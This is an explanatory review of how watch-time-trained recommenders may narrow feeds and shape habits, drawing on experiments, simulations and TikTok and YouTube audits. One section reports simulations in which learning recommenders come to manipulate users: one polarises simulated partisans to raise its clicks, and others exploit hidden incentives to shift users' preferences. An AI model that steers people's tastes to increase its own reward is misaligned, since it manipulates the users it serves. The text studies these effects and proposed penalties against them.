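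As with the DVD rentals, outsiders defined quality, since the researchers relied largely on ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses how trustworthy news outlets are. A person may think a satirical partisan page is unreliable and still be glad to see it. Asking for an "ideal" news feed also invites people to give a respectable answer. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure in the interviews by having people design a feed for someone else, but those feeds did not show what participants wanted for themselves.

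A larger experiment removed content that many people dislike and measured whether users stayed. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them, chosen at random. The extension aimed to hide anything that at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. It hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, and few people would have noticed.

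People then used the sites less. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there. The effects were weaker on YouTube, where the extension hid only comments. Participants also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites such as Reddit, so it is unclear whether they saved any time overall.

People spent less time when toxic posts were hidden, but this doesn't necessarily mean that hiding the posts made them worse off. Someone may dislike a hateful post and still be unable to resist reading the replies. To test for this, the researchers showed posts to another 4,120 people and recorded who clicked to see the comments. They also asked how much money each person would want for reading similar posts in a future task, since a person who finds the posts unpleasant should want more.

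People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity had no such effect, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its cleaner equivalent. Toxic posts can therefore attract clicks from people who would rather not see more of them, although some readers enjoy the profanity.

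Both experiments used text, and the extension worked only on desktop browsers. They support the idea that people can engage with content they do not endorse, but neither measured how often this happens in video feeds on phones.

### Can people's answers be trusted?

People may exaggerate their wish to use their phones less because it sounds responsible, but that alone does not easily explain Allcott and colleagues' results. At the start of their study, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, far fewer than went on to use them. About 58% of those who had the tool would give up at least some money to keep it, close to the share who had said they used their phones too much. People who wanted to cut back more also tended to value the tool more. Participants may still have wanted to please the researchers, but they would have had to put up with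 some inconvenience for weeks to do so.

Surveys inside an app have a harder problem with who answers. Chang and colleagues point out that few viewers respond and that those who do are self-selected. Viewers who are enjoying themselves may be more likely to answer than irritated ones, or less likely. Only a small minority of those surveyed gave Yang and colleagues their TikTok histories, and this minority may have been unusually curious about their habits or unusually unworried about privacy.

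*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes regret as a comparison between what a person got and what they could have had. Viewers can make that comparison only in hindsight. Someone who tries ten videos to find one good recipe may regret the other nine, even though trying them was a sensible way to search. Even a recommender optimised only for reflective preference would produce some regret of this kind, so the share of regretted videos would overstate how often it served its viewers badly.

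What people regret also changes over time. According to *Before You Scroll Again*, people tend to feel more regret in the short term about things they did, while regret about things they failed to do builds up over the years. At midnight, a viewer may regret watching videos of arguments, but ten years later may barely remember them and regret never having learned to cook.

People who set limits in advance aren't judging their use in hindsight, but they may misjudge how tired or bored they will be. Participants in the 2020 experiment underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent app use. When they overrode a limit, some were giving in to temptation, and others may have had a good but unforeseen reason to continue.

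Another check is whether people feel better after cutting back. People the economists paid to use the apps less reported better concentration and less distraction, and their overall well-being score rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Measures of happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no clear change. The reduction lasted only a few weeks, but the results fit better with the idea that people could happily give up many hours of viewing than with the idea that viewing was making most of them miserable.

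## How could training on watch time reinforce a habit?

Someone who regrets an evening spent watching videos of people arguing may open the app the next day and find more such videos. One possible reason is that the recommender is showing more of what held their attention before, while their tastes stay the same. Another is that watching the videos has strengthened their taste for them. A third is that a recommender trained to maximise viewing over weeks may choose videos partly for their effect on what the person will watch later.

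A viewing log would look much the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Recommending a wider mix of videos would fix a feed that had simply become too narrow, but it might not change a taste the viewer had developed.

### A feed that concentrates while tastes stay fixed

Suppose a feed contains two kinds of clip. Compulsive clips hold a viewer for 12 seconds on average, and clips the viewer would endorse on reflection hold them for 10. Compulsive clips make up 30% of the feed at first. After each round of training, the system sets each kind's share of the feed to its share of the watch time in that round.

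In the first 100 clips, the 30 compulsive ones produce 360 seconds of viewing and the 70 endorsed ones produce 700. Compulsive clips therefore account for 360/1,060 of the watch time, or 34%, and that becomes their share of the next feed. It is easier to follow the odds, meaning the compulsive share divided by the endorsed share, because each round multiplies them by 12/10:

odds after n rounds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 1.2ⁿ

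| Rounds | Odds | Compulsive share | Average watch time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 30% | 10.6 seconds |
| 5 | 1.07 | 52% | 11.0 seconds |
| 10 | 2.65 | 73% | 11.5 seconds |
| 20 | 16.43 | 94% | 11.9 seconds |

Over 20 rounds, watch time per clip rises by 12%, while endorsed clips fall from 70% of the feed to 6%. The viewer would still watch each kind of clip for as long as at the start. A two-second difference in watch time is enough to change the feed this much because the system applies it again in every round.

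The growth depends on dividing the feed in proportion to total watch time, which reflects both how often the system showed each kind of clip and how long each clip held the viewer. If the system used average watch time per showing instead, compulsive clips would settle at 12/22 of the feed, or 55%. If both kinds held the viewer for 10 seconds, a system using total watch time would keep compulsive clips at their starting share of 30% indefinitely. A system that always chose the kind with the longer predicted watch time would show only compulsive clips from the next round on. Real rankers score individual videos and combine several predictions, so none of these rules describes YouTube or TikTok exactly.

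If the two watch times were swapped, the same loop would reduce compulsive clips to about 1% of the feed after 20 rounds, so concentration isn't harmful in itself.

The example also assumes that neither kind of clip runs out, that the viewer keeps coming back, and that the system never explores, meaning it never shows videos to learn how the viewer responds. Exploration changes the outcome. If the system fills a tenth of each feed at random from a stock that is 30% compulsive, the compulsive share levels off at 66%. If it fills a fifth at random, the share levels off at 48%.

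Boredom can have a similar effect. Suppose the viewer watches each compulsive clip for one second less for every 10 percentage points their share rises above 30%. At a share of 50%, the viewer watches them for 10 seconds each, the same as endorsed clips, and the feed stops changing. But this works only if bored viewers swipe away sooner, because their boredom would not show up in the log if they kept watching.

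### Training on the system's own recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated a feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At every step, each user chose one item, guided by their own view of the items and by the order in which the system listed them. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked about six times as good.

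The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system given perfect information about how much each user would value each item. They trained the methods once in one version and retrained them at every step in another, using all the data so far, including choices that the methods' own recommendations had influenced.

Repeated training made users behave more alike without a matching increase in the value they got from their choices. Users who got relatively little value tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's. As with position bias at YouTube, the data did not separate an item's appeal from its place in the list.

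These results support the idea that a feedback loop can distort behaviour while tastes stay fixed. They are weaker evidence about habits, because each user could choose an item only once. The simulation also measured how similar users became to one another, which doesn't show whether any one person's feed narrowed, since individual feeds can narrow while growing less alike.

Chaney and colleagues also point out that tests on data collected under an existing recommender favour new recommenders that resemble it. A team that relies on old logs may therefore underrate a system that would break the loop. Chance can also affect how popular an item becomes. In the simulations in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), errors from this kind of training made the same item's popularity vary widely between runs.

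### When watching changes the viewer

Suppose the viewer in the worked example acquires a taste for compulsive clips, so that each round lengthens their views of these clips by a tenth of a second. After ten rounds the compulsive share is 79%, compared with 73% when tastes were fixed. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the feed alone. Views of compulsive clips would have lengthened to 13 seconds in the log, but an improvement in the clips could also explain that.

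Whether an acquired taste keeps growing depends on how people respond to repetition. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a person's interest in an item, or a category of items, as a number that is positive for interest and negative for dislike. In their simplest version, each showing changes it like this:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

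Here k is the effect of the current level of interest on the change, and b is a constant push up or down. The long-run result depends mainly on k:

| Value of k | Effect of showing the item again and again |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Interest moves away from −b/k, up or down, at a growing rate |
| 0 | Interest changes by b each time |
| Between −2 and 0 | Interest settles at −b/k |
| −2 | Interest alternates between two values |
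| Below −2 | Interest swings up and down by larger and larger amounts |

If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 6.7 after twenty. A mild dislike of −1 deepens to −6.7 in the same way. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.2, an interest that starts at 1 rises towards 2 and stays there. (An interest that starts exactly at −b/k never moves, whatever k is.)

Real reactions also vary by chance, so Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of runaway, which they call degeneracy. Interest is weakly degenerate if, given unlimited time, it will eventually pass any limit. Roughly, this happens if interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. Weak degeneracy falls far short of a habit, because an interest that nearly always returns to normal can meet this condition.

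Interest is strongly degenerate if it moves towards an extreme and never comes back, which is closer to what people mean by a runaway habit. This happens if, in addition, the size of each step is limited and extreme interests become more extreme by at least some fixed amount per step on average. But the theorem does not show that viewers respond in this way, and the researchers note that nobody can observe interests directly.

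In this model the recommender affects the viewer by controlling how often each item appears. The simulated viewer chose from 100 items, with five on offer at each step. Every click or refusal moved the viewer's interest by a small amount that depended on the item. Even random recommendations pushed interests towards extremes, though more slowly than the other systems did. Systems that learned from clicks soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items.

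Exploration had a more complicated effect than in the worked example. Adding a little randomness to a system that already knew the viewer's interests made the drift faster, because the system found items that reinforced interest more strongly. Larger amounts slowed the drift.

A steady supply of new items could stop the drift altogether in systems that kept exploring, because no single item appeared often enough to become a habit. Video platforms constantly receive new uploads, but these may not help someone who likes videos of arguments in general, since each new one would reinforce the same interest.

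### A viewer who always exceeds the prediction

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a person's response to one item to predict their response to similar ones. Their own model describes each viewer and each item by a short list of features and combines the two lists into a score. A high score means the viewer will probably like the item, and the system shows high-scoring items more often.

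The viewer's tastes drift towards whatever the system already expects them to like. For an item with a positive score:

true chance of liking = predicted chance + γ × (1 − predicted chance) × drift

The sensitivity, γ, measures how easily the viewer is swayed. The drift depends on the score, and is largest for items the viewer moderately likes and smaller for items they already have a firm opinion about. Suppose γ is 0.5. At a score of 1, the system predicts a 73% chance that the viewer will like the item, but the true chance is about 85%. The system therefore raises the score, and the viewer's taste for the item grows again. By a score of 2, the predicted chance is 88% and the gap is only about half a percentage point, so the process is very slow.

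Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's estimate of the viewer's tastes becomes more extreme with every update, provided that the items differ along every feature the system uses and the initial estimate includes some preference. Complete indifference is the only estimate that updates could leave unchanged, and any slight preference moves the estimate further away from it. Facebook (2021), where three of the four researchers worked, summarised the result as showing that even a slight preference for a category can lead to ever higher concentrations of it.

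The conclusion follows closely from the assumption that viewers always like a liked item slightly more than the system predicts. Under that assumption, the system's predictions can never catch up. If boredom sometimes made viewers like an item less than predicted, the proof would no longer apply. The proof also does not show how fast the estimates grow, and a drift that takes decades would matter little.

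In simulations, a category that made up only 0.1% of the available items took up a growing share of the feed for viewers inclined towards it. Ordinary items with similar features led the system to the rare ones. The feed narrowed less when the system updated its estimate of the viewer's tastes more slowly.

Kalimeris and colleagues could not change how fast Facebook's live video recommender learned, so they tried a simpler remedy. They found people for whom a classifier had flagged more than 25% of a week's videos as borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and left the feeds of a similar group unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

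The researchers conclude that the narrowed feed had been giving people a worse experience. That may be right, but the replacement videos could also have been a kind that people comment on more, whether or not they like them. The published results do not include watch time or viewers' opinions. They show that a platform can weaken this kind of loop without losing interactions, at least for one type of video over three weeks, but not that anyone's tastes had changed in either direction.

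### Viewers who react

A viewer who notices that their tastes are changing may start refusing recommendations. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model this with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. When a person clicks on recommended content, their next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people they know and the content. If they refuse the content, the average does not include it.

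The original opinion limits how far the loop can shift someone's opinion, even if they always click. For example, a person with no social contacts might have an original opinion of 0 and a feed that always pushes towards 1. If the original opinion has a weight of 0.5, the current opinion 0.3 and the content 0.2, constant clicking brings the opinion to about 0.29, where it equals 0.3 times itself plus 0.2. If the person then stops clicking, the content's weight passes to the other two terms, and the opinion moves more than 60% of the remaining distance back to 0 at each step.

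The "reactive" users in the model reduce their chance of clicking whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the recommendations and other people's opinions are both far enough from a reactive user's original opinion, that chance eventually falls to zero. Reactive users give up some enjoyment, but they are better off overall if they care enough about keeping their opinions.

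Resisting the feed's influence takes a good deal of self-knowledge, because the viewer has to remember their original opinion and notice that it has changed. Someone who is easily tempted may notice the change and click anyway. Friends who keep clicking can also pass on the feed's influence. In an autoplaying feed, the viewer has to swipe away from a video instead of just not clicking on it.

Viewers can also try to influence what the system learns. In Shirali's model, viewers refuse tempting videos to get a better feed later, and *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses game theory to analyse what users can achieve by amplifying content collectively. A model that leaves out such choices may overstate the effect of recommendations.

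Political content shows some sign of this. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, compares automated audits with records of real users. In the audits, scripted accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or false content. Real users mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. Most simulated viewers in the models above behave more like the scripted accounts.

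### Systems that plan ahead

The training described so far does not reward the recommender for changing anyone's tastes. A ranker that predicts only the next view, like YouTube's in 2016, does not credit earlier recommendations for later watch time.

Reinforcement learning credits a clip for the later viewing it causes. Suppose the opening clip of a long-running feud holds viewers for 6 seconds, while an ordinary clip holds them for 10. People who have seen the opening then watch each of the next 20 clips about the feud for one second longer than they otherwise would. A short-horizon ranker chooses the ordinary clip, but a system trained on the whole session chooses the feud clip, because it loses 4 seconds now and gains 20 later.

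The system can learn this without a concept of taste, from data showing that the sequence produces more viewing across many viewers. The same training could favour a slow first chess lesson that gives someone years of pleasure.

It is hard to keep a system focused only on immediate reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to "cooperate", which lowers its reward by half a point now and adds a whole point to the next round. A learner trained only on the immediate reward should not cooperate, and with ordinary training methods it almost never did.

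The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round received the extra point in the current one, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. Cooperation became common, although each learner still trained only on immediate rewards. In a separate test without this selection, another standard method, Q-learning, also kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it came to associate cooperating with the reward for having cooperated before.

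The same researchers found something similar in a simplified news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in that type of article, and readers who disliked the top story used the service less, so interests shifted under any training method. Selecting the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps made predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and one type of reader came to dominate the audience sooner. These extra shifts appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate.

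Companies also choose between versions of a recommender. If a platform repeatedly keeps whichever version produces the most viewing after a month, it could favour versions that change people's habits, even if its engineers train every version to predict only the next view. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between environments so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

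*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if, in some situation, it would make a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The paper distinguishes this from the possibility of learning such behaviour, which exists whenever a system can earn more reward by influencing its users' interests.

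Their simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that was rewarded for clicks. In each session, it made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The researchers designed the simulation so that showing partisan users content from the opposing side made them more likely to click on content from their own side, an effect loosely based on studies of social media.

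The recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing content, which they rarely clicked on, and then it switched to left-wing content for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, content that user already preferred.

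A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10% chance of clicking on right-wing content, so making seven right-wing recommendations instead of left-wing ones would lose about 2.1 clicks. If those seven raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing content to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, the last 15 recommendations would bring in 5.25 more clicks.

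However, a simple strategy that did not deliberately polarise users earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. The comparison also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out manipulation, though five invented users are weak evidence for either point.

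### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Their method trains a model on past recommendations and choices to infer each person's current tastes and predict how they will change. The company can then run a new recommender on simulated versions of its users.

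It also needs a standard for judging the changes, since people's tastes develop anyway. The researchers use both the person's initial tastes and the tastes the person would have developed with random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. A penalised recommender earns reward for items that suit the person's current tastes and also for items that would have suited them by both of these standards.

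The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the average total engagement value of users' choices, judged by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
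|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but users would have found its choices worthless before their tastes changed. The short-horizon recommender also changed users' tastes, although less strongly. Removing a system's incentive to change its users would therefore not remove its influence on them.

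The penalty kept the long-horizon recommender much closer to both standards. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight. Engagement was 8% lower than with the short-horizon system, but 30% lower than with the long-horizon system without a penalty, which is the comparison a company already using that system would make.

These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it made the unpenalised system look much less harmful than it was. For one unpenalised system, the model estimated a score of 7.17 on the sum of the three measures, while the actual score was 3.36.

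Choosing the standard is harder than settling the mathematics. Holding people to their starting tastes would discourage a recommender from introducing anyone to chess. A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects whatever people upload. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that "tastes" in this model are whatever explains a person's current choices. A penalty on change could therefore preserve a habit that someone would like to break, such as losing every evening to arguments.

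Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related remedy, rewarding the system for the engagement that an early model of the user predicts instead of the engagement it gets. The system would then get no reward for changing the user. But if the user became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep making recommendations based on their earlier interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans also suggest dividing the work between a short-sighted component that represents the viewer and long-horizon components that represent other interests, such as those of creators.

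The evidence for planned steering all comes from simulations that researchers designed so that steering was possible and increased the system's reward. YouTube and Meta have published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the same conditions may exist on real platforms, but the simulations do not show that any deployed system has learned to steer its viewers. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had not yet been measured.

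A company could test for steering by adapting Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. It could train one recommender on simulated viewers whose tastes respond to the feed and another on viewers whose tastes do not, and compare what the two recommend. If the first kept recommending videos that reduced watch time at first but increased it later, the company would have good reason to suspect steering. It would still need an experiment with real people to test whether their tastes change as they do in the simulation.

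## Do feeds narrow as they learn from watch time?

Researchers who can't see inside a recommender can use automated test accounts to check whether a real feed narrows. These accounts usually get more of whatever they respond to, often within an hour or two of viewing. But the change levels off, and in recent TikTok audits other material still made up between a tenth and a half of most feeds. Few of these audits separate the effect of watch time from that of likes and follows.

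### Two accounts that differ only in watch time

To isolate the effect of watch time, researchers run two new accounts at the same time, in the same country and with the same settings. One watches every video for the same share of its length, and the other watches certain videos for longer. If their feeds differ by more than chance would explain, the extra watching is the likely cause.

Chance explains much of the difference between accounts' feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. They measured similarity by the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, so two videos sharing 2 of 10 hashtags scored 20%. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only 10% similar on average. Comparing a single cat-watching account with a single ordinary one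 would therefore have shown very different feeds even if TikTok had ignored the first account's interest in cats.

In some tests, one account in each pair watched 25 randomly chosen videos for longer in each session. In others, it watched videos for longer if they had hashtags about subjects such as food, pets and gaming. By a looser measure of similarity, the paired feeds were about 2% less similar in the last 125 videos than in the first 125 when the longer views were random, and about 1.4% less similar when they followed the hashtags. The feeds of accounts without any special behaviour stayed about as similar to each other.

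These changes are small, and the feeds grew apart slightly more when the longer views followed no pattern. Feeds can also grow apart without either one narrowing. Accounts that spent longer on videos with the chosen hashtags were shown a steadily rising share of them, which is a better sign of narrowing.

Measuring the popularity of recommended videos gave the opposite result. When accounts watched random videos for longer, the average popularity of their recommendations fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the accounts they were paired with. Researchers often expect popularity to fall as a feed becomes personalised, because the feed moves towards niche subjects. Mosnar and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion.

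The researchers conclude that watching now affects a TikTok feed more than following or liking does, whereas an audit published in 2022 found that following had the largest effect. However, when they requested TikTok's records of their accounts, the records included almost every view but omitted most of the likes and follows. The accounts had used TikTok's website, and the same gap appeared for ordinary people who used only the website. If the recommender never received the likes, their audit can't show how much liking would have mattered. It does support the claim that watching alone can change a feed. The Wall Street Journal reached a similar conclusion in 2021 using more than 100 automated accounts, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025).

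### Watching Shorts for 3 seconds or 60

Two 2025 audits of YouTube Shorts seem to disagree about what longer watching does. Both teams used logged-out browsers with no history. Each session opened a video on a chosen subject and scrolled through 50 recommendations.

In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) started from 4,000 videos about Russia, China, the war in Ukraine and the South China Sea dispute. They ran each session in two ways. In one, a script watched every video for 3 seconds. In the other, it watched each video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model rated its title, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant).

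The researchers added up the relevance scores along each chain of recommendations. Dividing their totals by 50 gives an approximate average per video:

| Subject | Every video for 3 seconds | Relevant videos for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, broadly | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| China, broadly | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Longer watching roughly doubled the relevance of recommendations about Russia and more than doubled it for China, but made little difference for the two specific conflicts. Dagtas and colleagues interpret this as a rapid narrowing in which early signals reinforce themselves. Their figures don't show that the feed narrowed, because they measure relevance to a subject rather than variety. An average of 0.32 on this scale means that between 16% and 32% of the videos were at all related to Russia, so at least two-thirds of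 the feed was about something else. The researchers also used the same model to choose which videos to watch and to score the results. If it wrongly counted some type of video as relevant, the script would watch more of that type and the score would rise.

For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) collected 685,842 videos, starting from videos about the South China Sea, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and a range of general categories. In each session, a script watched every video for the same time, either 3 seconds, 15 seconds or the whole video up to 60 seconds. Whatever the watch time, relevance to the two political subjects fell close to zero at the first recommendation. Entertainment became the dominant subject, the tone of the videos became more cheerful, and views and likes rose sharply.

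The different viewing rules may explain why the two audits got different results. One script watched every video for 60 seconds, whether it showed a dancing dog or a naval standoff, so its watch times gave the recommender no evidence of a preference. In the other audit, the script gave long views only to relevant videos. This explanation is an inference, since neither team ran both rules in the same experiment. But on the South China Sea, the one subject the audits share, relevance was very low in both, even when the script watched relevant videos for longer.

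Watching the opening video for a full minute didn't make the next recommendation any more relevant, possibly because the system had chosen it before the script finished watching. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) explain in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* that YouTube loads recommendations below a Short as soon as it opens. They also found that recommendations moved towards popular, less varied material sooner on Shorts than among longer YouTube videos.

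Cakmak and colleagues suspect that YouTube favours entertainment over politics. They may well be right, but their design can't rule out that the recommender defaulted to popular videos because it had almost no data about the viewer. In that case, a session that started with an obscure branch of pottery might have drifted towards comedy just as fast.

### How far a TikTok feed follows an interest

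Longer audits with logged-in accounts give the recommender much more data to learn from. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 accounts in the summer of 2024, most of them for about a week and around 3,000 videos. They assigned each account an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against that interest. If the video matched, the account replayed it, liked it and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account skipped the video after 5% to 10% of its length.

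TikTok detected the interest quickly. On average, matching videos became noticeably more common after 66 videos for the gaming accounts and 140 for the food accounts. The researchers estimated that browsing 200 videos takes about an hour and a half. Over the whole run, gaming videos made up 67% of what the gaming accounts saw, and food videos made up 52% of what the food accounts saw. Food made up only about 3% of the feeds of several gaming accounts.

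The feeds did not keep narrowing. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. This looks more like a steady mixture, with about a third of the videos on other subjects, than a feed that shows more gaming after each gaming video. A recommender that keeps exploring can produce such a plateau, as it did in the worked example of a self-reinforcing feed.

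Accounts that got more matching videos still had less variety, measured by the proportion of new hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The proportion of new hashtags falls in any long feed because common ones keep coming back, so the comparison between accounts is more informative than the decline over time. Baumann and colleagues also wanted to compare these accounts with ones that had no interests, but TikTok removed the accounts without interests.

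*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, published March 2026) tested whether the topic makes a difference. The audit used 68 accounts and covered four polarising topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and American politics) and one neutral topic, cooking. The main tests had eight accounts per polarising topic, four on each side of the argument.

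Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 suitable videos. It then spent up to an hour a day on the For You feed for 15 days. A language model examined each video's description and audio transcript. The account watched suitable videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

One group of 32 accounts started with 25 cooking videos and 25 on a polarising topic. Videos on these two topics soon rose to about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all were about cooking. After three days the accounts searched for and watched another 25 videos on the polarising topic, which barely changed their feeds.

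Another 32 accounts started with only the polarising topic, although they still watched any cooking videos that came up. Over the 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic saw these totals:

| Polarising topic | Videos recommended on the topic |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos gradually overtook those on vaccination and climate change. Flat-earth videos became more common for about five days before cooking overtook them too. Political videos, by contrast, quickly reached 60% to 80% of the feed, and cooking settled at about a quarter without ever displacing them. For most of the period, only 10% to 20% of the feed was outside the accounts' interests, although that share briefly rose to about four-fifths near the end of the third and sixth days.

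Pecher and colleagues say popularity doesn't fully explain these differences, because the leading hashtags for vaccination and American politics had been used a similar number of times. TikTok may restrict some topics more than others. While the researchers were choosing search terms, TikTok often displayed a message that climate-change searches were unavailable. Whatever the cause, TikTok can detect a user's interest in a topic and still recommend very few videos about it.

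The political accounts mostly saw videos from the side they had started with, and the balance between the sides did not shift over time. Four other accounts watched both sides of American politics equally. They got far more videos opposing right-wing politics than supporting it, and the imbalance grew slightly over time. The researchers think news events during the audit may explain this.

Neither TikTok audit isolates the effect of watch time, because every account also liked the videos it watched and followed creators or bookmarked videos. Pecher and colleagues ran their audit on TikTok's website, where likes may not affect recommendations. If they didn't, watch time would have influenced the feeds more than the design suggests, but the audit didn't test this.

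### The feeds of real viewers

People watch less predictably than scripted accounts. They can ask TikTok for their viewing history under European data-protection law, and some give it to researchers. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues studied the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 such donors.

The researchers had to infer why TikTok had recommended each video. They counted a video as following from earlier behaviour if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos and the person had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end. A little over half of the videos passed this test. Some would pass by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the videos between people, and about 20% of the shuffled videos passed. Allowing for this, they estimate that TikTok was using people's known interests in 30% to 50% of its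 recommendations.

The share rose over about the first 100 videos and then stayed roughly level. Part of the early rise comes from the method, because the first few videos have little before them to match. The level stretch is evidence against continued narrowing, at least over the first 1,000 videos, but it can't rule out every kind. If half of someone's feed matched six interests in the first week and only one in the third, the share would be half in both weeks.

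People with the most personalised feeds watched 93% of each video's length on average, compared with 84% for people with the least personalised feeds. They also liked 14% of videos, compared with 3%. These differences don't show that watching or liking caused the personalisation, because a feed that suits someone also gives them more to finish and like. The test also counts resemblance to liked videos as personalisation, so people who like a lot of videos will tend to score higher.

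Viewing histories also can't show what the same person would have watched without choosing for themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this for political videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

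For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", followed recommendations by a simple rule: take the top suggestion beside the video, pick a random one from beside it, or pick a random one from the home page. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the accounts:

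effect of the person's choices = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule led to

On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. It didn't change noticeably over the 60 videos. Earlier audits of partisan recommendations did not include a real person's choices for comparison.

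The researchers also had accounts with a far-right history switch to mostly moderate videos. The suggestions beside the video lost their partisan lean within about 30 videos. The home page changed more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still included a few far-right videos after 90. A narrowed feed can therefore widen again if the viewing changes.

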